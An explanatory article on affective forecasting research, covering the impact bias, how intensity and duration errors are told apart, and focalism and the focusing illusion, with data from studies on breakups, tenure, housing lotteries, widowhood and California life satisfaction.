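# Affective forecasting errors: how people mispredict what will make them happy, and who should correct them

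## What affective forecasts are and how their accuracy is measured

An affective forecast is a person's prediction of how they will feel at a later time or about a later event. (Psychologists use "affect" to mean emotions and moods together.) *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who expects tonight's party to make them sad. They may stay at home, or go and bring a friend, and whether they choose wisely depends on how the party would really have made them feel. Larger choices, such as whom to marry or which career to follow, also rest at least partly on affective forecasts. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) argues that many questions about the future are really questions about feelings. In its example, a person who wonders what a share price will do mostly wants to know how happy the money will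 make them.

Around 1990, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell began to study how well people can predict their own tastes. Most early researchers collected forecasts without comparing them with what people later felt, so they could not tell how accurate the forecasts were. In the 1990s, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson built a research programme on that comparison and named the field. Its founding paper, *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), reported six studies in which people overestimated how long bad events would upset them. This work led to the field's best-known claim, that people tend to overestimate the effect of events on their feelings (the impact bias).

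### The four parts of a forecast

A forecast has four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad (its valence), which emotion it will be, how strong it will be, and how long it will last. A person can get some of these right and others wrong. If a man expects to be furious for a week after a row with his brother, but is mildly hurt for an afternoon instead, he has predicted only the valence correctly.

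People seldom mispredict the valence of their feelings, at least for kinds of events they have experienced before. Wilson and Gilbert describe a simulated dating game in which college students competed with another student of the same sex for a hypothetical date. Every student who made a forecast expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, and winners were in a better mood than losers on average. People can get the valence wrong when an experience is new, such as a first roller coaster ride.

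People can usually also predict which emotion they will feel when the situation is simple. People who read descriptions of pictures knew that a snarling wolf would frighten them more than a kissing couple would, and that a filthy toilet would disgust them more than the wolf. Emotions in social situations are harder to predict. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance described a job interview to women and asked how they would react if the interviewer asked them sexually harassing questions. The women expected mainly anger, and 68 per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one of the three questions. When the researchers staged the interview with other women, those women mainly felt fear, few reported anger, and all of them answered every question. The first group had correctly predicted that the emotion would be negative, but anger and fear lead to different behaviour, and people who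 imagine only the anger may blame women who do not confront a harasser.

The strength and duration of a feeling cause the most trouble, and they are hard to tell apart. A feeling rises after an event, peaks and fades. Suppose a football fan predicts that she will rate her happiness at 8 out of 9 the day after a win, but when the day comes she rates it at 6. She may have been as elated at the final whistle as she predicted and then calmed down sooner, or she may never have been that happy. One rating cannot show which happened. Several ratings could, but predicting a whole curve of feeling is a lot to ask of people, so most researchers measure only how strong a feeling is at one point after the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) state explicitly in *Accuracy and Artifact* that their own studies concern strength at a given time and leave the time course aside.

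### How the studies work

In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event, such as their candidate winning an election, and to rate how they will feel a set time afterwards. Once that time has passed after the real election, the same people rate how they actually feel. The error is the forecast minus the later rating.

Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert studied first-year students whose university was about to assign them to houses by lottery. The students predicted how happy they would be overall a year later in different houses, on a scale from 1 (unhappy) to 7 (happy).

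| House | Mean forecast | Mean happiness a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable | 3.43 | 5.37 |
| Desirable | 5.96 | 5.45 |

The students expected the house to make a difference of about two and a half points, and it made almost none. Their forecasts were too low for the bad houses and too high for the good ones, so both errors exaggerated the effect of the house. Averaging the errors across all students would have partly cancelled them out. Interpreting the direction of an error therefore requires knowing whether the event was good or bad.

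The advantage of this within-person design is that each participant supplies both numbers, but the forecast can influence the later report. Someone who said on Monday that they would be miserable on Tuesday may feel bound to say so on Tuesday, or may actually feel worse because they expected to. Wilson and Gilbert cite an experiment that supports the second possibility. Participants looked at six cartoons, of which the last three were not very funny. Those told that earlier viewers had found all six very funny rated the last three as highly as the first three, and a hidden camera recorded more amusement on their faces than on the faces of people with no expectations. This influence usually makes people look better at forecasting than they are, though occasionally they notice a disappointment and like the thing even less, which has the opposite effect. The risk is greatest when the forecast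 comes right before the event, and a gap of a year, as in the housing study, should reduce it considerably.

A simpler problem is that the expected event may not happen. Each morning in a diary study by Moeck and colleagues, participants named the event they were least looking forward to that day. The researchers had to discard 28 evening reports because the event never happened.

In the between-person variant, one group predicts and another reports, so making a forecast can't influence the reports. In the dating game study, the experimenters randomly decided which "experiencers" won or lost, then compared their moods with the forecasts of students who had only imagined the outcome. Because nobody supplied both numbers, the researchers could say that forecasters as a group expected a worse mood than losers reported, but not which forecasters were wrong or by how much. The comparison also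 requires the two groups to be alike. Random assignment makes this likely in a laboratory, but researchers can't randomly assign divorce, and people who have divorced may differ from those only imagining it in ways that affect their mood.

The two designs fail in different ways, so using both helps. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) ran two cross-sectional studies, which measure each person once, and one study that followed people over time. They asked people to predict how happy they would be after entering or ending a romantic relationship, and found that the predictions were generally inaccurate.

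### What stands for the feeling

No instrument measures happiness directly, so nearly all researchers compare forecasts with people's own ratings of how they feel. Participants might shade these ratings to look good, but many report feeling less happy than they predicted, which is unlikely to make a good impression. Behaviour in one version of the dating game also fits the ratings. The experimenters offered a herbal drug that would supposedly lift the mood, and students who imagined losing asked for a larger dose than students who had actually lost.

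The measured accuracy of a forecast depends on whether people report how they feel in the moment or look back on the whole day or week. Moeck and colleagues collected both kinds of report from 209 adults in Australia. Each evening, participants predicted how they would feel the next day on scales from 0 to 100. They then rated their feelings on their phones up to nine times during that day and once more at its end. Their forecasts of negative feeling were almost 6 points higher than the average of their momentary reports, but showed no reliable error when compared with the evening report. Forecasts for the whole week were about 16 points too high compared with momentary reports and 8 points too high compared with retrospective reports.

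Momentary and retrospective reports measure different things, so it makes little sense to average them. People judge a past experience largely by its worst or best moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Patients remember a colonoscopy by its most painful moment and its last minutes, so a longer one need not seem worse afterwards. People can also misremember how they felt before an event. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by a group that ranks social problems by their effect on wellbeing, cites kidney patients who, after a transplant, recalled their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had rated it at the time. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts match retrospective reports more closely than momentary ones because people draw on memory for both. If so, forecasts and recollections agree partly because they share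 the same errors, and a forecast that matches what someone recalls in the evening may still be wrong about how they felt during the day. Momentary reports are the better test of forecasts about what an experience is like while it lasts.

Life satisfaction is a person's judgment of their life, which can differ from how they feel. The parent of a newborn may be tired and irritable for most of the day and still rate their life very highly. A forecast of feelings should therefore not be compared with a report of life satisfaction, or the reverse. The most popular question in this field, how happy someone is "in general these days", falls somewhere between the two, and psychologists disagree about whether people understand it the same way when they predict as when they report.

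### Absolute and relative accuracy

Researchers measure the accuracy of affective forecasts in two ways. Absolute accuracy is how close the forecast level of feeling is to the experienced level. Relative accuracy is the degree to which higher forecasts go with higher experienced levels, measured with a correlation or a slope. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

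In an invented example, five people predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how happy they will be on the first day of a holiday, and the day might turn out in one of two ways.

| Person | Forecast | Experience, case A | Experience, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Ben | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Carla | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Dev | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| Erik | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Mean | 70 | 50 | 70 |

In case A everybody is 20 points too optimistic, but the ranking is perfect, from Ana at the top to Erik at the bottom, and the correlation is 1. In case B the group's average forecast is exactly right, but the correlation is 0, so the forecasts don't help predict who will enjoy the day. Dev, for example, expected little and had the best time of anyone. The average is right only because the errors cancel, since four of the five people were wrong by 10 or 30 points.

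Which kind of accuracy matters depends on the decision. Ana, wondering whether the holiday is worth its price, needs absolute accuracy, because she has to know how happy it will make her. A clinic that gives people the results of HIV tests may care more about relative accuracy. Samuel Gosling, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, explains that patients may on average be less upset by a positive result than they expected, but counsellors still want to know in advance who will take it hardest. Gosling and Michael Tyler Mathieu reanalysed the raw data from 16 within-person studies, with 1,074 participants, and concluded that people forecast better by the relative measure than by the absolute one. According to Levine and colleagues, the average correlation they found was .28, which is better than chance but low enough that a counsellor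 who relied on patients' forecasts would often prepare the wrong patient.

Ranking people by how happy they will be also differs from ranking one person's own days or options, and someone choosing between two holidays needs the second kind of ranking. Moeck and colleagues measured the two separately. People who forecast 10 points more positive feeling than others did, on average over the week, felt about 8 points more of it. But when a person forecast 10 points above their own usual level for a particular day, that day was only about 2.6 points better than usual. The first figure overstates people's foresight, since anyone who is cheerful by temperament, and knows it, can do well on that measure without foreseeing anything about tomorrow. The second shows some foresight about particular days, but not much.

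To compare forecasting errors across studies that use different scales, researchers convert them into a common unit, most often Hedges's g. Here, g is the difference between the mean forecast and the mean experience, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of .2 is small, .5 is medium and .8 is large.

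Levine and colleagues calculated a g of 1.01 for the housing study, which is a large error by this standard and well above the average of .55 they found across 84 studies. Like any difference between means, g measures only absolute accuracy. In case A, the five holidaymakers would score about 1.3 before the correction, a very large error, even though their ranking is flawless. In case B, they would score zero.

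## Overestimating how strong and lasting feelings will be (impact bias)

People show the impact bias when they overestimate how much an event will affect their feelings. They may expect a feeling to be stronger at a given time than it turns out to be (intensity bias) or to last longer than it does (durability bias). The football fan who predicted an 8 and reported a 6 may have made either error.

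When Gilbert and colleagues started the field in 1998, they described only a durability bias, because they thought people could judge the strength of a feeling fairly well but not its duration. They also thought duration often matters more to a decision. Nearly everyone knows that divorce hurts, so a person considering one mostly needs to know how long the hurt will last. But several of their studies measured happiness only once after the event, so they could not tell whether people had overestimated the strength of their feelings or the duration. In 2003 Wilson and Gilbert conceded that all the results so far were consistent with either error or both. Researchers now prefer "impact bias" because it covers both.

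### Why strength and duration are hard to tell apart

In a simple model, a feeling has strength A when an event happens and fades to A·exp(−t/τ) after t weeks, where τ (tau) is a constant. About 37 per cent of the feeling remains after τ weeks, so a larger τ means a slower recovery.

Suppose a woman who is about to lose her job correctly predicts that her distress will start at 30 points on a 100-point scale. She expects the time constant τ to be 8 weeks, but it is 2. For week 4 she predicts 30·exp(−4/8), or about 18 points, but she feels 30·exp(−4/2), or about 4. A researcher who measures her distress only in week 4 finds an error of 14 points and might conclude that she overestimated how strong her distress would be at the start, when she only overestimated how long it would last.

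Her colleague makes the same forecast and is right about how fast his distress will fade, but it starts at only about 7 points. By week 4 it is also down to about 4.

| Weeks after the event | Forecast of both | Her distress (wrong about duration) | His distress (wrong about initial strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 7 |
| 2 | 23 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Her error starts at zero, peaks just before week 4, and then shrinks as both curves approach zero. His error is largest on the first day and shrinks after that. So researchers who take several measurements to tell the two errors apart need to take the first one very soon after the event. Real feelings don't follow such a neat curve, but the same problem arises with any feeling that fades.

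The usual definitions don't solve this problem, because the woman's overestimate of how strongly she would feel in week 4 still counts as an intensity bias. *Mispredicting distress following romantic breakup* (Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues, 2008) therefore uses narrower terms. An "initial intensity bias" is an error about the starting level (A in the model), and a "decay bias" is an error about the rate of fading (τ).

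Some of the causes that Gilbert and colleagues suggest would affect one quantity more than the other. People may imagine a worse version of the event than the one that happens, which would make their A too high. For example, "going blind" could mean losing one's sight slowly from a congenital defect or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. People may also imagine their first reaction and then adjust too little for the passage of time, which would make their τ too long. False beliefs about how events feel could distort either quantity, and experience doesn't always correct them because people misremember how they felt. Research on two other causes, neglect of everything else that will happen (focalism) and neglect of the mind's defences (immune neglect), is extensive enough to discuss separately.

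### Breakups, tenure and an election

In their first three studies, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to rate or predict their general happiness on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy). Each study included a good event and a bad one.

Study 1 compared different groups among 532 students at the University of Texas at Austin, based on whether and when they had been through a breakup. The 194 who had never had one rated their happiness at 5.27 and predicted it would be 3.89 two months after a breakup. The 36 who had gone through a breakup in the past two months rated their happiness at 5.42, and the 302 whose breakup was longer ago rated theirs at 5.46, so neither group was less happy than the students who had never had one.

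The 334 single students showed no bias when they predicted how happy they would be after starting a relationship. Their current happiness averaged 5.17, and their predictions for six months into a relationship averaged 5.79. Students who had been in a relationship for up to six months reported an average of 5.91, and those in longer relationships reported 5.71.

The breakup result has two weaknesses. People who take breakups especially hard may cling to their partners or avoid relationships, so the students who had never had a breakup might in fact have suffered more from one. They may also have imagined their partner leaving them, while many of the students who reported on a real breakup had ended the relationship themselves.

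Study 2 dealt with the second weakness by using an event that hardly anyone wants, being denied tenure. Assistant professors at American universities eventually come up for tenure, a permanent post, and those who fail usually have to leave. Gilbert and colleagues wrote to the current assistant professors at one university and to people who had come up for tenure there in the previous ten years. They received replies from 33 assistant professors, 47 people who had gained tenure and 20 who had not. The assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in each of the ten years after gaining tenure or being denied it.

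| Outcome and time since decision | Mean forecast | Mean reported happiness | Number reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| Failed to gain tenure, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Gained tenure, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |
| Failed to gain tenure, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |

The forecasts exaggerated the effect of both outcomes for the first five years, but showed no reliable error for the next five. The assistant professors expected the disappointment of rejection to fade, predicting that their happiness would rise from 3.42 to 4.97, but they expected the first years to be much worse than rejected professors reported. They seem to have misjudged how long the disappointment would last. However, nobody measured how rejected professors felt in the first weeks, so they may also have been less unhappy from the start than the forecasts implied.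 The evidence about the early years is also thin, because it comes from only seven people and both errors only just reached statistical significance.

In Study 3 the same people forecast their happiness and later reported it, so the researchers didn't have to compare different groups. An experimenter asked 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 Texas governor's election how happy they would be in a month if their candidate won and if their candidate lost. George W. Bush beat Ann Richards, and the researchers reached 25 of the voters by telephone a month later. (The paper's table lists 15 losers and 10 winners, while its text has the numbers reversed.) Richards supporters had rated their happiness at 5.00 before the election and predicted 4.07 after a defeat, but reported 5.33. They had also come to think better of Bush, although they had predicted no such change and he hadn't yet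 taken office.

Bush supporters had predicted 4.90 and reported 4.40. Gilbert and colleagues count this forecast as accurate because the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the study had so few Bush supporters that it could easily have missed a real error of half a point.

Gilbert and colleagues pooled the three studies and found a moderate bias for bad events (an effect size, expressed as a correlation, of about .4) and little or none for good events (.02 to .12, depending on the method). The housing lottery fits this pattern, since students' forecasts were almost two points too low for undesirable houses but only half a point too high for desirable ones. Gilbert and colleagues had expected this asymmetry because they think people actively soften bad feelings but do little to prolong good ones. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that losing a partner or a job may be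 a bigger event than gaining one. People would then reasonably expect the loss to affect them for longer, which would leave more room to overestimate.

### Tracking breakups over time

Eastwick and colleagues followed 69 first-year students at Northwestern University who were in a relationship when the study began. Every two weeks, the students reported whether they were still with their partner. Those still in the relationship predicted how distressed they would be at four later times if it ended in the next two weeks. Over six months, 26 of the relationships ended, and those students then reported their distress at the matching times.

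The students overestimated their distress at the first report after the breakup by 0.79 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Their actual distress then fell slowly, at about the rate they had forecast. Ten weeks later, their forecasts were still 0.64 points too high. Because the error was there from the first report and didn't grow, it points to an initial intensity bias rather than a decay bias. If Eastwick and colleagues had measured distress only at ten weeks, they could have mistaken the gap for a failure to foresee recovery.

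The study also helps test whether forecasts are too high because forecasters imagine being left, while others report how they felt after leaving. The 14 students who ended the relationship had forecast their distress almost perfectly. The seven who called the breakup mutual overestimated theirs by 1.10 points, and the five whose partner ended it by 1.89. Those five went through the kind of breakup that people presumably dread most, and they still made the largest errors, but five people are too few to settle the question.

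Two features of the study weaken the case against a decay bias. With only 26 people, Eastwick and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference between the predicted and real rates of recovery. And because the students answered every two weeks, some had broken up many days before their first report. If distress fades quickly in those first days, as in the case of the woman who lost her job, much of the recovery would already have happened, and an error about duration would look like an error about initial strength. Eastwick and colleagues cite an experiment that measured feelings much sooner after the event. People who lost a bet were less unhappy than they had predicted, by about the same amount immediately and ten minutes later. But ten minutes is too short to show much about how people recover from serious events.

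### What people really adapt to

To know whether people overestimate how long feelings last, researchers need to know how long feelings actually last. Hedonic adaptation is the return of feelings towards their earlier level after a lasting change. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people have a personal set point of happiness to which they return. In 1978 Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published a study of lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents. Psychologists still cite it as evidence that great fortune and misfortune change happiness less than one would expect. But the researchers interviewed people only after the event, so they couldn't observe how happy each person had been before.

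Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, can show this. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey. From 1991 to 2004, it asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10, and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer compared each person's prediction at the first interview after an event with their satisfaction about five years later. They measured both as changes from that person's usual answers more than three years before the event, so that general pessimism would not be mistaken for an error about a particular event, such as widowhood. They also adjusted for age, region and calendar year.

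| Event | Change in satisfaction in the first year | Change predicted for five years later | Actual change five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Unemployment after a plant closure | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On average, widows and widowers returned to their earlier level of satisfaction after about three years. The benefit of marriage was mostly gone after five years. Separated and divorced people also recovered, though for divorced people the worst year was the one before the divorce. German law generally required couples to live apart for at least a year before divorcing, so many had begun to recover by the time they divorced.

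People do not fully adapt to unemployment. Five years after losing their jobs, they were still less satisfied on average than before, even though that average includes those who had found work again. Those who stayed unemployed all five years showed no recovery. For people who lost their jobs in a plant closure, the drop in satisfaction was too small to distinguish from zero after five years, but it was clear again in later years. Satisfaction also stays lower after disability, on average.

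People can overestimate how much an event will affect them even when they never fully adapt to it. The newly unemployed correctly expected a lasting drop in well-being, but predicted one more than twice as large as the actual drop. Pessimists may be more likely to lose their jobs, which could explain part of that error. But the error was even larger after plant closures, which put people out of work whatever their outlook, so this explanation is less likely.

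Odermatt and Stutzer also calculated how much of the change people failed to foresee. Widowed people's satisfaction rose by 1.26 points over the next five years, but they had predicted only about half of that. The unforeseen share was also about half for marriage and for job loss after a plant closure, and about a third for unemployment in general. Odermatt and Stutzer found no reliable error for separation and divorce. The marriage error was only marginally significant, and it shrank to about a third of its size when they included only people who had answered both at the start and five years later.

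These results seem to conflict with those of Eastwick and colleagues, who found no error about the pace of recovery. But the German survey measured life satisfaction, not distress, and people made their predictions after the event. A new widow already knows how bad she feels, so she can only be wrong about what comes next. In the decay model, the predicted fall in the loss from 1.24 to 0.62 points over five years implies a τ of about seven years. The actual loss fell to 0.48 points in one year, which implies a τ of about one year. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but it shows how large an error about duration can be even when people know how strong the feeling is at the start.

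Widows and widowers might have mispredicted their circumstances rather than how they would adapt to them, for instance because they did not expect to find a new partner. But Odermatt and Stutzer found that people who stayed widowed for at least five years had been too pessimistic by almost the same amount. The survey might also have produced some of the error, because it always asked about the future right after the present, and people may have adjusted their first answer only a little. But separated people answered in the same order and predicted their recovery almost exactly. Newly bereaved people may also feel that it would be improper to tell an interviewer that life will soon be good again. That could explain some of the widowhood result, but hardly the result for people whose plant had closed.

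### When people underestimate their feelings

People sometimes underestimate their feelings instead, such as how much mild sexism will hurt, how sad a fictional story will make them, or how pleased they will be with a prize that is almost certain or far in the future. Buechel, Zhang and Morewedge (2017), in *Impact bias or underestimation?*, offer one explanation for errors in both directions. They argue that people pay more attention to the specifications of an event, such as its size and probability, when they imagine it than when they live through it. A real event takes up so much attention that little is left for these details, so someone who has just won $100 thinks about the money and hardly at all about the odds.

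If this is right, forecasters exaggerate how much each specification matters. People usually enjoy a large prize more than a small one, but by less than they expect, so they overestimate the pleasure of the large prize and underestimate that of the small one. Wins are less exciting when they are more likely or further away in time, so people overestimate the pleasure of unlikely or immediate wins and underestimate that of likely or distant ones.

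| Specification | People tend to overestimate the feeling when the event is | People tend to underestimate the feeling when the event is |
|---|---|---|
| Size | large | small |
| Duration | long | short |
| Probability beforehand | unlikely | likely |
| Distance in time | near | far off |

"Duration" here means the length of the event, such as a commute, not how long the feeling lasts afterwards. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Buechel, Morewedge and Zhang (2016) describe two experiments that vary two specifications at once. They predict the greatest overestimates when both specifications lead people to overestimate, as with a large and unlikely prize, and underestimates for an event that is both short and far off. When one specification leads to overestimates and the other to underestimates, as with a large prize that is almost certain, the errors should partly cancel.

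In six experiments, Buechel, Zhang and colleagues (2014) found that forecasters overestimated how much the odds of an outcome would affect people's feelings, whether the outcome was good or bad. The error disappeared when the experimenters either distracted forecasters from the odds or drew the attention of people experiencing the outcome to its odds. This strongly supports an explanation based on attention. The error also shrank when forecasters imagined a more emotional outcome, presumably because it took up more of their attention, as a real event would.

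On this account, the impact bias is prominent partly because researchers chose to study large events, such as breakups, lost careers and deaths. Buechel and colleagues would expect people to overestimate their feelings about such events. Researchers who had started with small pleasures that were likely to happen might have found mostly underestimates.

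## Giving too much weight to one thing (focusing illusion)

Buechel and colleagues explain forecasting errors by what people pay attention to, as do two older ideas, focalism and the focusing illusion. In focalism, people predict how an event will make them feel but neglect the other events that will fill their time and thoughts. In the focusing illusion, people overrate how much one factor matters to happiness because their attention is on it.

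A student who thinks people in Los Angeles must be happier because of the sun shows the focusing illusion. He overestimates how much sunshine contributes to a good life. Focalism, by contrast, involves predicting the effect of an event while forgetting what else will be happening. A football fan shows it if she expects Saturday's win to keep her happy until Wednesday and forgets that she has a deadline on Monday and a car to get fixed. A list of next week's appointments might correct the fan's forecast, but it wouldn't help the student judge how much sunshine matters.

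Psychologists often treat focalism and the focusing illusion as the same error. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, note that Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, had independently called the same thing a focusing illusion. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) cite both papers when they define focalism. Hsee and Zhang (2004) do distinguish overlooking other events from giving too much weight to an event's unique features. However, they cite the California paper for the first error, and it fits the second better.

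Schkade and Kahneman explain the focusing illusion partly by how attention shifts over time. Lottery winners soon spend much of the day thinking about other things, such as food or gossip, while someone imagining a winner's life thinks about the money.

### Life satisfaction as a weighted sum

In a simple model, a person's satisfaction with life is a weighted sum of their satisfaction with its parts:

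S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the person's satisfaction with one part of life, such as work or friends, and each w is that part's weight. The weights add up to 1. In the focusing illusion, paying attention to one part raises its weight and so lowers the others.

The numbers below are invented. They describe two students, one in California and one in the Midwest, on a scale from −5 to +5.

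| Part of life | California | Midwest | Weight in daily life | Weight when attention is on climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social life | 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Studies | 3 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Money | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Climate | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

With the everyday weights, both students score 2.45. With the other weights, the Californian scores 2.76 and the Midwesterner 1.96, a false difference of 0.80. Someone who judged every part of these two lives correctly could still get the overall comparison wrong by using the wrong weights.

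Parts of life that are the same in both places don't affect the comparison, so a person looking for differences can easily forget how much those parts matter. Here, social life and studies provide nearly all of each student's satisfaction but none of the difference between students.

### Are people happier in California?

Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 undergraduates at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. They randomly assigned students to rate either their own life or that of a student with similar values and interests at another of the four universities. Students rated satisfaction with life overall, then with 11 aspects of it, from −5 to +5. They also rated how important each aspect was, from 1 to 5.

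The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, after adjustment for demographic differences between the samples.

| Aspect | Students rating themselves | Midwesterners imagining others | Californians imagining others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
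| Job prospects | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

After adjustment for differences between the samples, students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected a Californian to be more satisfied than a Midwesterner. The expected gap was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations. The adjustment matters because the Californian sample included many more Asian American students, who reported lower satisfaction. But even without adjustment, white students, the only group large enough to compare separately, had nearly identical averages, at 2.98 in California and 2.95 in the Midwest.

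The students in the Midwest had not grown to like their winters, which they rated about four points lower than the Californians rated theirs. So adaptation can't fully explain why the two groups were equally satisfied overall. Schkade and Kahneman argue that people seldom think about the climate when they judge their own lives, so they give it little weight. Students in both regions rated job prospects, studies, money, safety and social life as more important than climate.

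Schkade and Kahneman tested whether attention changes the weights by comparing students who imagined someone in their own region with students who imagined someone in the other region. The second group should notice the difference in climate more. They rated climate as more important (3.28 versus 3.06), but the shift was much smaller than in the invented example.

A mediation analysis, which tests whether one difference can statistically account for another, provides further evidence that students expected Californians to be happier because of the climate. The expected gap in happiness disappeared once the analysis adjusted for how satisfied students thought each person was with the climate. Expected satisfaction with cultural opportunities also accounted for the gap, while job prospects, money, safety and social life did not. However, each student gave all these ratings in one sitting, so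 a student who viewed California favorably may have rated both its climate and its people's happiness highly for that reason. Schkade and Kahneman acknowledge that such a halo effect may have influenced some of the results.

Besides giving some parts of life the wrong weight, the students misjudged how satisfied people were with some of those parts. They expected Californians to be much more satisfied with their cultural opportunities than Midwesterners, but the students in California were hardly more satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that a big city offers more to do, but that residents often visit its attractions only when friends or relatives come to stay.

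Equal life satisfaction doesn't prove that the two groups felt equally good from day to day. Schkade and Kahneman believe that one region is more pleasant to experience than the other. Their study shows that people overestimate how much climate affects the way people judge their lives, but it doesn't establish how much climate affects their moods.

The study also didn't follow anyone who moved. George Loewenstein and Shane Frederick came closer to comparing expectation with experience. They asked one group how various changes would affect their well-being over the next decade, and another group how similar changes had affected theirs over the past decade. The first group expected future changes to affect them more than the second group thought past changes had. But the second group relied on memory, and neither group reported both a forecast and an outcome.

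### Football fans and the rest of their week

Wilson and colleagues tested focalism by making people think about the rest of their week before they made a forecast. If people overestimate the effect of an event because they neglect everything else, this exercise should make their forecasts less extreme.

One to two months before a football game between the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech, 88 fans predicted how happy they would be in general after a win and after a loss. About half first completed a "diary" for a day shortly after the game. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, studying, meals and seeing friends, and then filled in what they would be doing each hour. The researchers presented the diary as part of a separate study.

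Fans who completed the diary expected to think less about the game over the next three days and expected their happiness to stay closer to its usual level. Their forecasts for the moment the game ended hardly changed, which makes sense if other activities only compete for attention later.

Two years later, the researchers asked 263 fans at the same universities to rate their happiness on Mondays or Tuesdays over five weeks. Fans were no happier after their team had won on Saturday than after it had lost. Some also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

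These two groups experienced different seasons, so the researchers also asked 27 Virginia fans for both a forecast and a later report. Virginia won the game. The fans without a diary predicted they would be 1.43 points happier than usual the next day on a 9-point scale, but they were 0.14 points less happy than usual. Those with a diary predicted a rise of only 0.08 points and were 0.54 points less happy than usual.

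The average error was therefore 1.57 points without the diary and 0.62 with it. But with so few people, the difference was not statistically significant by the conventional standard (p = .10). A second test was significant, but it compared the forecast made without a diary with the other three averages, not the two errors with each other. The evidence that the diary makes forecasts less extreme is better than the evidence that it makes them more accurate.

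The diary might have worked because people realised that other activities would distract them from the game, or because they expected the feelings from those activities to cancel out those from the game. To find out which, Wilson and colleagues asked 73 students to imagine a space accident that killed several astronauts and predict how they would feel. Some students first completed a diary with pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, while others completed one with only neutral activities, such as cooking. Both diaries made the forecasts less extreme by about the same amount. Neutral activities arouse little feeling that could cancel out sadness, so this result supports the distraction explanation.

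Students who completed the diary might also have guessed its purpose and given the forecasts they thought were wanted. In another experiment, 62 students imagined an American victory over Iraq. Some first completed a diary for a typical weekday, so that its dates would not link it to the forecast. These students predicted that they would be 1.08 points happier than usual, compared with 2.16 for the others, and none of them guessed the diary's purpose. Since both the accident and the victory were imaginary, nobody could check these forecasts against real feelings.

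Focalism can make people overestimate their reactions to good events as well as bad ones, whereas the other main explanation for the impact bias, the mind's defences against distress, could explain only the errors about bad events.

### What differs between two houses

Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert also studied why the students in the housing lottery expected their house to matter so much. The students' forecasts depended far more on the houses' physical features than on their social features. Yet when the researchers asked them directly what makes people happy, the same students correctly said social features matter more.

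A second experiment helped explain this mismatch. The houses varied greatly in their physical features but little in their social ones, and people paid too much attention to the features that differed. Psychologists call this an isolation effect.

The students may have been right to compare the houses by their physical features. If social life is about equally good in every house, it gives no reason to choose one over another, however important it is. The more attractive building may then be the better choice. The students' mistake was to overestimate how much the building would affect their happiness.

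Social features deserve more attention when they differ between homes. UBC News' *The psychology of buying and selling a house* (2016) quotes Dunn advising house hunters to consider how a place will shape their social relationships and not to get caught up in comparing physical features. This is good advice for someone choosing between a flat near friends and a larger house an hour away. It would have helped the students less, since all their houses belonged to the same university.

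Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, used panel data to compare home buyers' predictions of their life satisfaction in five years with what they later reported. Buyers became more satisfied after moving into their own home, but they overestimated the long-term gain. They may have focused too much on the home, or they may not have foreseen that they would get used to it.

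### Does the order of questions change the answer?

Schkade and Kahneman also cite an experiment that seems to show the focusing illusion when people judge their own lives. Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked college students how happy they were and how many dates they had gone on in the past month. Schkade and Kahneman report a correlation of .12 between the answers when the happiness question came first and .66 when the dating question came first. In the weighted-sum model, asking about dating first would give it more weight in students' happiness ratings.

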